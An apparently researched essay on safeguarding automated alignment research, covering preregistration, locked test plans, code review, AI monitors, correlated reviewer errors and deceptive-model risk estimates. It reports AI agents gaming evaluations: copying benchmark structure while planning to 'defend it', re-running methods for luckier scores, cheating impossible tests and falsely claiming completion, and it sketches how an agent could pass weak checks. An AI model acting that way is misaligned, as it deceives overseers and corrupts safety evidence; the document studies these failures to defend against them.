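*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template with several of these fields. The template is for experiments that study the behaviour of AI models, much as psychologists study people, so it suits a test of sycophancy well. Researchers record the exact model version, its settings and every prompt word for word. They also fix the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule, and how they will treat refusals and malformed replies. If a model grades the answers, they record that model's version and instructions too.

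In the template, researchers also describe the history of the experiment, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers who plan to test several models must list them all in advance and report every result. They may change the design partway through if they write the rule for changing it beforehand. For example, they could commit to using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

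To show why so much detail is necessary, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency for an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment.

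On her scale, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero to above one. A researcher could therefore choose versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

That range probably exaggerates the effect of arbitrary choices. The nine models may really differ, and so may the effects of near and distant anchors. Each version also used only one question, so some of the extreme scores may be noise. Vaccaro describes the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about whether models are prone to anchoring. More worryingly, she points out that a researcher could select three models that happen to agree and present them as evidence of a robust effect.

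Vaccaro quotes John Horton and colleagues, economists who see little benefit in preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search until something works, and that writing a plan restores some of the friction that cost used to provide. This is a good argument for human researchers, but an agent can write a plan as easily as it can run the experiment, so the requirement will do little to slow it down unless someone counts its plans.

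A public register could keep count of the plans. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems record every hypothesis in a machine-readable register before any simulation or automated laboratory test. The research software could do this with one automatic request, so skipping it would take deliberate effort. The register would also preserve failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish and which could help train later systems. Bisht and colleagues admit that it would be hard to get everyone to agree and comply. Companies may also want to keep their research secret. They could publish only hashes of their plans at first, but readers could then count the plans without being able to tell which ones tested the same claim.

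### A locked plan for the sycophancy result

Before the sycophancy agent retests its winner, it could file this plan:

| Field | Locked content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The winning variant agrees with users' false beliefs less often than the untrained model does |
| Files | Hashes of both models, the judge and its instructions, and the scoring and leak-search programs |
| History | 20 variants tried on the same 200 prompts; none tried on the new prompts |
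| Trial of the programs | Score 200 empty replies, and search for 20 planted beliefs. Stop if any empty reply counts as disagreement or the search finds fewer than 16 beliefs |
| Main test | 1,000 new prompts. Withdraw the claim unless the winner gives way at least 4 points less often, both on all the prompts and on those with no match in the training data |
| Baseline | Give the untrained model the winner's standing instruction. Withdraw the claim unless the winner is still at least 4 points better |
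| True beliefs | 500 prompts in which the user is right. If the winner disputes them at least 3 points more often, report that it contradicts users more, and do not claim that it is less sycophantic |
| Judge | A person reads 50 randomly chosen replies that the judge marked as disagreement. Withdraw the claim if two or more accept the false belief |
| Missing replies | Count them as giving way, for both models. Do not run them again |
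| Report | Give the result of every check, the plan's hash and the number of plans filed for this claim |

Someone other than the agent writes the new prompts, and the harness releases them only after the agent has filed the plan and the programs have passed their trial. If the scoring program fails its trial, the agent can fix it and file a new plan without using up the prompts, but the earlier plan stays in the log.

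The extra checks make a sound result slightly harder to report. Suppose the variant really reduces sycophancy by seven points, the standing instruction makes no difference, and nothing else is wrong. The variant would pass the main test about 92% of the time and every check about 85% of the time. A larger set of prompts would reduce this difference.

A pass would support only the claim in the first row, not the agent's explanation for it.

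### The closest experiment so far

No published experiment appears to have given agents this whole procedure, from naming failures to reporting failed checks, and measured how many false claims they made. CONFIRM's developers wrote its gates, so its agents do not have to think of failures themselves. Some proposals come with no evidence of benefit. *ResearchLoop* (2026), for instance, requires a claim to remain a hypothesis or a limitation until it has the right kind of evidence, but its developers explicitly do not claim that this improves research.

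The closest experiment comes from hydrology. *HydroMind* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol four open questions about modelling rivers, such as how to predict the flow below a dam. The agent studied each question under three harnesses. The first was a general coding harness, and the second added modelling tools that recorded every run. The third also added a research procedure, under which the agent wrote a design before running any model and recorded every change to it. The third harness was the only one under which the agent decided what would count as an improvement before seeing the final results.

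Fang and colleagues recalculated every comparison the agent reported and read the code behind it:

| Harness | Claims that did not hold | Claims with a statistical test, interval or decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| General | 7 of 23 (30%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| With modelling tools | 4 of 20 (20%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| With tools and procedure | 2 of 41 (5%) | 34 of 41 (83%) |

In all 13 false claims, the agent reported a difference that could have been random variation. A decision rule fixed in advance should prevent this error, so the result is encouraging. It provides much less evidence about leaks, biased judges or wrong explanations.

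The experiment was also small. The agent studied each question only once under each harness, and six of the seven false claims under the general harness came from its single run on the dam question. Without that question, the counts are 1 of 14, 2 of 16 and 0 of 36. Fang and colleagues also developed the software they were testing. The procedure had several parts, including regular written reviews of progress, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from deciding the criteria early.

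Other research is mixed. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Xia and Wang in which a rule that admitted only claims with recorded evidence cut the share of unsupported claims from about 13.3% to 4.9%. But Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which the language model explained far more of the variation in success than the harness did. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of those runs. If that is typical, the harness should apply the decision rule itself instead of reminding the agent to apply it.

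### Exploring freely and locking the final test

One objection is that fixed procedures make agents worse at research, as Wen and colleagues found in preliminary tests. Those tests measured how much the agents' scores rose but not how many of their claims were true, so a fixed workflow could slow the search and still prevent false reports.

Locking plans only for confirmatory runs largely avoids the problem. The harness logs exploratory runs too, and the agent must describe their results as exploratory. The agent needs a locked plan only for claims it reports as supported. Under this rule, Chen and colleagues' agents would have needed full plans for the ten winning methods, not for all 1,601.

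Even a confirmatory run can hit an unexpected problem. In one of Fang and colleagues' experiments, a model ran out of memory during training. The agent halved the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) for all the models and repeated all nine training runs, because changing only one model would have made the comparison unfair. A locked plan should allow such a change if the agent records it before seeing any test results. To make a change after seeing them, the agent should file a new plan and use new prompts.

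### Pilots before the plan

Another objection is that an agent can run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro would require a history of pilots and a statement that data collection has not begun. She accepts that researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Reputation may matter little to an agent, so it is better to make secret pilots impossible by having the harness withhold the prompts until the plan is registered.

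The agent can still write prompts similar to those in the real test and run a pilot on them. This is usually harmless, and even useful, because an agent that learns its variant doesn't work can abandon it before wasting the real test. The real test can still prove the agent wrong. But the pilot and test prompts may share a flaw. If every false belief in both sets is about geography, a variant that has only learned geography could pass.

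The harness must also stop the agent from repeatedly requesting new prompts until it gets a good result. It could allow one confirmatory test per claim, or count each further test and require stronger evidence. Either way, it would need to detect when a new claim is an earlier one reworded, which is harder than counting plans.

### Passing a check without serving its purpose

The most serious objection is that an agent may satisfy the wording of a check while defeating its purpose. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents reasoned this way about the rules against training on benchmark material. One planned to copy a sycophancy test's structure and vary the phrasing, noting, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

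An agent that writes its own plan can also choose weak checks. When Wei and colleagues varied the effect size a study had to be able to detect, the share of single-measure claims that passed the power gate ranged from 17% to 99%. An agent could lock the most lenient setting and truthfully report that it had passed a preregistered check.

The harness can set minimum standards for sample sizes and thresholds, and plant faults the agent does not know about. These measures would catch many weak checks, but they cannot ensure that the checks cover the claim. In Fang and colleagues' study, both false claims under the full procedure came from the dam question. The only criterion they list for that question is whether the model's water balance added up, which does not show whether one model predicts the flow better than another.

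An agent could do the same with the bug in the sycophancy score. It could fix the scoring program so that empty replies no longer count as disagreement, but a reply of a single full stop still does. The program would pass its trial on all 200 empty replies. The locked files would preserve the evidence, but someone would have to read the code to find it.

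## Code review by people and by models

A scoring program that treats a full stop as disagreement could pass every automatic check, so someone has to read it. Programmers have reviewed one another's code for half a century, and researchers have found that slow, careful reading can catch most of the known faults in a small program. Quicker reviews, which are now more common, mainly produce suggestions for making the code clearer.

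### Formal inspection

Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a procedure he developed at IBM. Four people take part: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from another project. Each studies the material alone. They then meet, and one of them, usually the programmer, explains the program piece by piece, following every branch, while the others look for errors. They record each error but don't discuss how to fix it. They cover about 150 lines an hour and stop after two hours, because by then most teams find fewer errors. The moderator later checks the fixes, and if these changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

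Fagan's most detailed figures come from a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote for the insurance company Aetna. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later tests found another eight per thousand, and six months of use revealed no more. The inspections found 82% of the known errors. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds.

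These figures probably overstate how well inspection works. They leave out errors that nobody found, come from only two projects, and combine two rounds of inspection. They also count trivial errors alongside serious ones. One of Fagan's sample reports lists code that copied the wrong part of a date into the year and, a few lines later, a redundant check for a space.

### Reading compared with testing

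In a controlled experiment reported in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) asked 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students to look for faults in short programs. The four programs contained 34 faults in total, and each person examined three of the programs, using a different method for each. Code readers worked out what each part of a program did without running it, combined these findings into a description of the whole, and compared that description with the specification. Functional testers ran the program on inputs chosen from the specification, and structural testers chose inputs that would make every statement run.

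Among the professionals, code readers found 16 percentage points more of the faults than testers, and they found more per hour. This is impressive because the professionals mostly had experience with functional testing and the programs had no comments. The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse, while in the other the three methods did not differ.

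The methods also found different faults. Readers were better at finding places where one part of a program made a false assumption about another, and functional testers were better at finding faults that sent the program down the wrong branch. Structural testers often didn't notice when the programmer had left out code, since no test can run missing code.

Testers noticed only 70.3% of the faults whose effects appeared in their own output. An agent's log could likewise contain clear evidence of a fault without anyone noticing it. Code readers also estimated most accurately how many faults they had found, while functional testers' estimates were unrelated to the number they had actually found.

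All 34 faults that Basili and Selby studied were in the code, not the specifications. If the sycophancy agent's specification is "count how often the model contradicts the user", a careful reader could confirm that the program does this and never ask whether the user was right.

### Whether checklists help

Fagan gave his inspectors checklists, with questions such as whether a condition tests the correct variable, but he did not measure their effect separately. Les Hatton measured it in *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections* (2008), using 308 inspections by industrial engineers. He found no evidence that checklists significantly improved the results. Differences between engineers were much larger, with the number of faults found per hour varying by a factor of ten.

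More specific instructions may work better. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili compared three ways of reviewing software requirements in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995). Reviewers with a general checklist found no more faults than reviewers who used whatever approach they liked. Reviewers who each received a procedure for finding one class of fault found more faults of that class than either of the other groups, and no fewer faults of other classes.

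Review of an agent's work may work better if each reviewer is given one named failure and a way to look for it. One reviewer could trace an empty reply through the scoring program, while another compares the instructions given to the two models being tested. General questions such as "Is the baseline fair?" and "Is there any leakage?" are easier to write, but reviewers can also more easily tick them off without checking the work.

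### Quick reviews and the comments they produce

Few companies still hold Fagan's meetings. In most modern reviews, one or two colleagues read a change on screen and write comments before the author adds it to the shared code. The largest early study of this practice covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. The company that sold the review software published a summary of the study on CM Crossroads in 2006.

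Reviewers at Cisco recorded far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change was longer than about 200 lines, or when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The company that ran the study therefore recommended reading at most 400 lines at a time, for no more than about an hour. But it did not know how many defects each change contained, and long changes may include more routine code with fewer faults. It also had a product to sell. The advice is still plausible, because Fagan had recommended an even slower pace, and Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) later found at Microsoft that a smaller share of review comments were useful when a change involved more files.

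In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change, and reviewers found almost no defects in these reviews. Authors may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. The company read 300 of the reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes. An agent's notes deserve more suspicion than a person's. One of Chen and colleagues' agents had copied a benchmark's format into its training data, and it planned to make sure "my description emphasizes" that the material was generic.

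In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius classified 759 defects found in industrial and student reviews. About 75% had no effect on what the software did, but fixing them made the code easier to understand or change.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that developers and managers at Microsoft said they reviewed code mainly to find defects. Yet only about 14% of the 570 review comments they classified concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change and the reasons for it. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Jacek Czerwonka, Michaela Greiler and Jack Tilford, also at Microsoft, reported that about 15% of comments concerned defects and at least half concerned maintainability.

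Despite that title, reviewers can find most defects even if few of their comments are about defects. If a program has a single serious fault and a reviewer reports it along with nine suggestions about names, only 10% of the comments concern a defect, but the reviewer has missed none. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need to know which faults were there, as Basili and Selby did. The Microsoft figures do show that a long list of comments is poor evidence of a thorough search.

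### Errors in the experiment itself

A reviewer of alignment research also has to judge the experiment, and people seem to be worse at this than at finding faults in short programs. Sara Schroter and colleagues tested 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They planted nine major errors in each of three papers about medical trials. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, and training made little difference.

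These reviewers saw only the paper, as most scientific reviewers do. A reviewer can spot a badly chosen comparison group that way, but cannot tell whether the analyst swapped the groups' codes or whether an agent ran the experiment 20 times and reported only one result.

People also can't read all the code that automated research produces. Suppose each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study had 400 lines of code. One person reading at Cisco's recommended pace would need about 1,600 hours to read them all, but only ten hours to read the ten winners. People could therefore check the final claims, but they would need models to monitor the search.

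### A model that reads the logs and code

Luo and colleagues measured how much a model reviewer gains from seeing more than the paper. They used research projects by the two automated systems they had earlier checked for four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it. Some pitfalls were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To create a leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match.

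The auditor was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received the task, the paper, and rules for detecting one pitfall, and had to classify the project as having that pitfall or not. In the second condition, it also received the code and the logs.

| Pitfall | Accuracy with paper only | Accuracy with paper, logs and code | Faults caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
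|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the paper alone. The extra material helped most with leaks, because the split between training and test data is visible in the code. Luo and colleagues do not report results for logs and code separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

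If the chance of a fault is 30% before the audit, then by Bayes' rule a pass from the auditor that read only the paper lowers it to 29%. A pass from the auditor with logs and code lowers it to about 12%.

The false alarms would be a serious problem if faults were rare. If this auditor had the same error rates on Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods, which include 39 known cheating attempts, it would catch about 31 of the attempts and raise about 470 false alarms. A first audit of this kind is useful only for choosing which projects to examine more closely.

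The test was also easier than an ordinary review in one respect, because the auditor knew which fault to look for. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model from 2025, and current models would probably do better. Seeing the logs and code should still help after the exact percentages are out of date, because even a perfect reader cannot find evidence that the paper leaves out.

### The two monitors in the August study

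Chen and colleagues used two monitors to review each method before training. The first checked the code for banned training data, such as benchmark material or a stronger model's answers.

The second monitor compares the code with the short paper in which the agent describes its method. It rejects the method if the code does something materially different. It also rejects a paper that omits an important detail, such as how the agent built the data or a training setting that another researcher would need. In Trehan and Chopra's study, a coding agent replaced a search with a simpler technique and kept the original title. A monitor like this should have caught that change.

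Both monitors have narrow tasks, which probably makes them more reliable but leaves many errors for others to catch. Neither is meant to check whether the evaluator counts empty replies correctly, whether the baseline is fair or whether the agent's explanation is true. Nor could they stop an agent from re-running an approved method to get a luckier score, which was the most common form of cheating.

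It would help to know how many violations the monitors miss. To test the first monitor, the researchers could submit methods with hidden benchmark material, some copied word for word and some rewritten, and count how many it approves. To test the second, they could change one training setting in the code without changing the paper.

### A critic that knows which faults remain

Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, measured how well a model can catch faults when it knows exactly what to look for. He used mutation testing, which plants many small faults in a working program and counts how many the program's tests detect. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the initial tests. A critic then received a list of the faults these tests had missed, including the changed lines, and had up to four rounds to write new tests to catch them.

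In the second of two preregistered experiments, Otterson generated five initial sets of tests for each of four Python programs and froze each set before the critic began. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the critic too, the new tests caught an average of 78% of the remaining faults (95% interval 59% to 94%). Averages for individual programs ranged from 50% to 99%. A computer checked whether each test had caught a fault, so the result did not depend on a model's opinion.

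The 78% shows that a model can usually write a working test once someone has named the fault. This is encouraging for failure-mode checks, which also begin with a named failure, although a fault in a line of code is much easier to specify than a misleading experiment. Because the critic had the list of faults, the 78% does not measure the share of unknown faults that a model reviewer would find.

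The first experiment produced a false result despite preregistration and many automatic safeguards. It compared Claude Sonnet 5 with a critic from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The OpenAI critic seemed far better (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but the harness had cut off Claude's longer replies at 16,000 tokens and rejected the incomplete tests. Nothing crashed, and the log recorded a plausible reason for each rejection. An adversarial review of the finished analysis found the fault by examining why those particular rounds had failed. After Otterson corrected the limit and repeated the affected runs where he could, the p-value was 0.0625.

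A model from a different family then reviewed the manuscript and found another problem. Each critic had started from its own randomly generated set of tests, so a difference between critics might only reflect a better or worse starting set. Otterson ran the second experiment to remove this flaw. Two anecdotes from one project don't show how often such reviews succeed, but both faults were in the comparison itself, which the automatic checks had treated as sound.

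### Unprompted reviews by models

Models find fewer errors when nobody tells them what to look for. Guijin Son and colleagues (2025) tested this with SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among these 91, although some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody noticed.

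Those models are now old. The newer Claude Opus 5 did much better in Ebadian and colleagues' tests, but it could compare a flawed experiment with the original. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewer agents had no original to compare against and still raised many of the objections that human experts made. Current models can give useful criticism of research, but these studies do not measure what share of serious errors the models would miss in an agent's work.

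Studies of automated code review in companies often measure whether developers act on a model's comments. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2025), Umut Cihan and colleagues report that developers resolved 73.8% of a model's comments, and that the average time to finish a change rose from just under six hours to more than eight. Developers evidently thought many of the comments worth acting on, but, as with human reviewers, the resolution rate doesn't show how many comments concerned serious faults.

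### Why reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer is valuable only if it finds some of the errors that the first one missed. The chance that both miss an error is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

In Hatton's study of checklists, individual engineers found about 53% of the faults and teams of two found about 76%. If two people each miss 47% and their misses are independent, together they should find 1 − 0.47² = 78%. The real teams came close, so two people reading the same code missed fairly different faults.

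People who write programs independently can still make the same mistakes. Engineers had proposed protecting critical systems by running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence system, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases.

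The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the cases, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in theory, but it sometimes gave the wrong answer because of the computer's limited precision.

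A second agent that rewrites the sycophancy scoring program could fail for the same reason. If the specification doesn't mention polite evasions, such as "That's a common view, and there's a lot of truth in it", each agent has to guess how to count them, and both may guess the same way.

Models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more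 similar as their abilities improved, and that models acting as judges favoured answers from models that resembled them.

These studies used tasks such as exam questions, so they do not give a figure for reviews of research. Still, given their results, it is risky to treat two approvals as independent. If two reviewers each miss 22% of leaks and their misses are independent, about 5% of leaks get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the leaks that the first one missed, the share rises to about 13%.

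Otterson's second experiment may show a shared blind spot. On one program, Claude's initial tests always missed ten planted faults. With Claude as the critic, the new tests caught five of them in each of five runs. With the OpenAI critic, they caught all ten in four runs and seven in the other. The faults that remained involved small numerical tolerances. Across all four programs, the OpenAI critic's tests caught 18 percentage points more of the faults left by the initial tests, but one run with a cut-off reply accounted for more than half of that difference. Otterson cautions that he compared two whole set-ups, including their software limits, so the difference may not come from the models' training.

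In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating. Using another company's model for one of these jobs would be an easy precaution. Asking the same model several times can also help catch errors it misses by chance, but would do little about an assumption it makes every time. Zhengran Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that combining several automated reviews of the same change improved a score that accounts for both faults found and false alarms by up to 44%.

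Reviewers can also be given different information. One could receive the sycophancy agent's explanation and look for evidence against it, while another receives only the code and data and works out what the experiment shows. If the second reviewer describes the result as "the model contradicts users more often", the agent has a rival explanation to test.

### What a reviewer should receive

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of research by AI systems. A reviewer of an alignment claim also needs the locked plan and every failed run. For the sycophancy result, each would expose different errors:

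| Material | What a reviewer could find |
|---|---|
| Locked plan | The agent changed the threshold, or left out a check it had promised |
| Code and settings | Empty replies count as disagreement, or only one model received the standing instruction |
| Training data, prompts and replies | A test belief appears in the training data, or the judge mistook a firm opening for disagreement |
| Complete log, including failed and abandoned runs | The agent tried 20 variants, re-ran the winner, or dropped a run that gave a worse score |

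The raw log matters because a summary can hide the fault from reviewers, as happened with Trehan and Chopra's evaluating agents. The harness should write the log and assemble the package so that the agent cannot choose which failures to include. If the log is too long for one person to read, separate models can read sections of it and refer suspicious passages to a person.

Ferman and Finamor found that errors are easier to miss when a result is expected, so a reviewer should read the plan and code first, write down any objections, and only then see whether sycophancy fell. The reviewer should read the agent's explanation last. Writing an explanation may help the agent catch its own mistakes, as it apparently helped Cisco's developers catch theirs, but a reviewer who reads it first may check only what it mentions. Some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers,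 so a model reviewer must treat everything in the package as evidence and not follow any instructions in it.

The people running the project should occasionally give the reviewer a package with a planted fault, without disclosing it. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its approval is some evidence that a package is sound, but not proof. The planted faults should include both coding mistakes and mistakes in the experiment, such as a test set in which every user is wrong.

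Finally, an objection needs consequences, or an agent may just add caveats, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did. A harness could withhold the claim until the agent has run a test that answers the objection and someone else has decided that the test is adequate. For example, if a reviewer suspects that the judge is counting polite evasions as disagreement, the agent could write 50 such evasions, have a person confirm that the evasions accept the false belief, and see how the judge scores them.

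## Alignment questions with no agreed test

A person can read a polite evasion and tell whether it accepts a false belief, but nobody can tell from a log whether a model will deceive people a year from now. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could give developers wrong answers to questions like the one about future deception, and great confidence in those answers.

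They imagine a developer that uses each generation of agents to study the next. The agents' experiments feed into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new model and puts it to work on its successor. Even if the first agents aren't scheming, Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail, for four reasons:

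1. Alignment research includes hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear measure of success.
2. Human judgement errs systematically on these tasks.
3. The agents' work will therefore contain errors that nobody detects.
4. Even if every study is correct, people or agents may combine the studies into an overconfident assessment.

### Which tasks are hard to supervise

Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Judging what an honesty test implies about a deployed model is much harder. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they test something else and judge how far the result applies.

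In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only need to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they can check ideas against experiments and new predictions. In conceptual research, they have to rely on thinking and argument, because no experiment or proof will settle the question before they need an answer.

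Carlsmith classes much of alignment research as normal science, including experiments on whether auditors can find a hidden objective in a model. He is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues, but he accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine very different experiments into one estimate of risk. The first premise therefore seems right, although it may apply to a fairly small part of alignment research.

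A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter had found very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and blamed a false assumption behind one of the measurements. Carlsmith's definition partly answers this objection, because it concerns how people can check an idea, not how they come up with it. But the example is a warning about agents, which could repeat a measurement a hundred times without noticing the assumption behind it.

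### How reliable human judgement is

Bowkis and colleagues support the second premise with an example from the history of science, which shows that experts can share an error for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could safely wait for better experiments, but a developer might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after deploying a dangerous model.

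In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), natural language processing researchers saw 45 pairs of research ideas from their own areas and predicted which idea in each pair would work better. The majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while a system built on language models was right 64.4% of the time. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. They also spent only nine minutes on each prediction.

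This result shows unreliable judgement, but the premise is about systematic error, which a larger panel of experts would not correct.

People may be better at judging arguments than at judging conclusions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects 951 critiques of positions on topics such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. For each critique, human experts rated how central the point it attacked was to the position, how strongly it attacked that point, and whether its claims were correct.

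In one position, a moral "ought" is supposed to follow from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts rated the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. All three experts gave full marks for strength to a different critique, according to which the hidden "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true.

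A reviewer could use the same approach on a safety claim. Reviewers can agree, without knowing whether the model is honest, that "the tests look nothing like real use" is a central objection to a claim about deployment. The ratings are still partly subjective. Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458, so a model's high score on the dataset mostly reflects agreement with one careful person.

### Errors that survive review

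Current models make errors under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues report that when a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that 29% of GPT-5.5 samples contain a false claim to have finished. But people caught these errors, so the figures do not measure how many others went unnoticed.

The main argument for expecting undetected errors is that developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, which removes the errors reviewers can see and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. At first they catch 83 of the 100. If training then eliminates every kind of error they caught, 9 obvious and 8 subtle errors remain, and the same reviewers would catch only about 57% of those.

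The number of errors that get past review has also fallen, from 17 to about 7. Selection makes the remaining errors harder to find, but the research gets worse only if the agents also take on harder questions or produce so much work that reviewers start to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues expect both. They also expect agents to make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under study that it is being tested. Once someone has identified that failure, it is easy to check for by rerunning the test with a neutral file name.

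### Ten studies with one assumption

The fourth premise is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a model is deceptive. They run ten studies. An honest model would pass each study 80% of the time, and a deceptive one would pass 40% of the time. Each pass doubles the odds that the model is honest. If the studies are independent, ten passes multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the chance of deception falls to about 0.1%.

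Now suppose all ten studies assume that a deceptive model can't tell a test from real use. If the assumption is false, a deceptive model behaves well in every test and passes as often as an honest one. Let q be the probability that a deceptive model can do this. After n passes, the odds of honesty grow by a factor of

1 / [q + (1 − q) × (1/2)ⁿ].

With q = 20%, the results are very different:

| Studies passed | Chance of deception if the studies are independent | Chance of deception if they share the assumption |
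|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

The factor can never exceed 1/q, or five. Ten passes are worth little more than two independent ones, and another 90 would add almost nothing. A separate experiment that lowered q to 5% would help far more, reducing the chance of deception to about 5%. Even if all ten studies were sound and honestly reported, multiplying their results as if they were independent would understate the risk by a factor of about 170.

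Studies can share errors through the agents that run them, the people and models that review them, or the methods they use. For example, Chen and colleagues' August study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to invent the scenarios and to judge the replies in its Petri audits. If that judge is too lenient towards a particular style of answer, the audits of all ten alignment failures could be wrong in the same direction. The number of methods also overstates the variety of the evidence, since 98% of the agents' methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

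Known overlaps are fairly easy to allow for. The harder problem is an assumption so familiar that nobody thinks of it as one.

### Automating only what researchers can measure

Developers could avoid much of the problem by automating only research with a measurable result. Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, explain that they chose this kind of task because they can use a benchmark to test whether a method works instead of relying on fallible human judgment.

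People still had to choose the benchmarks. The team read about 25 test items and 25 model responses for each candidate before admitting it, so human judgement came in earlier, where the agents could not influence it. This is an improvement, but any mistake in choosing a benchmark affects every method later scored on it. Held-out tests don't always reveal such mistakes. For power seeking, the hidden test used new games from the same collection the agents had trained against, so it could not show how well behaviour in text adventures predicts behaviour elsewhere.

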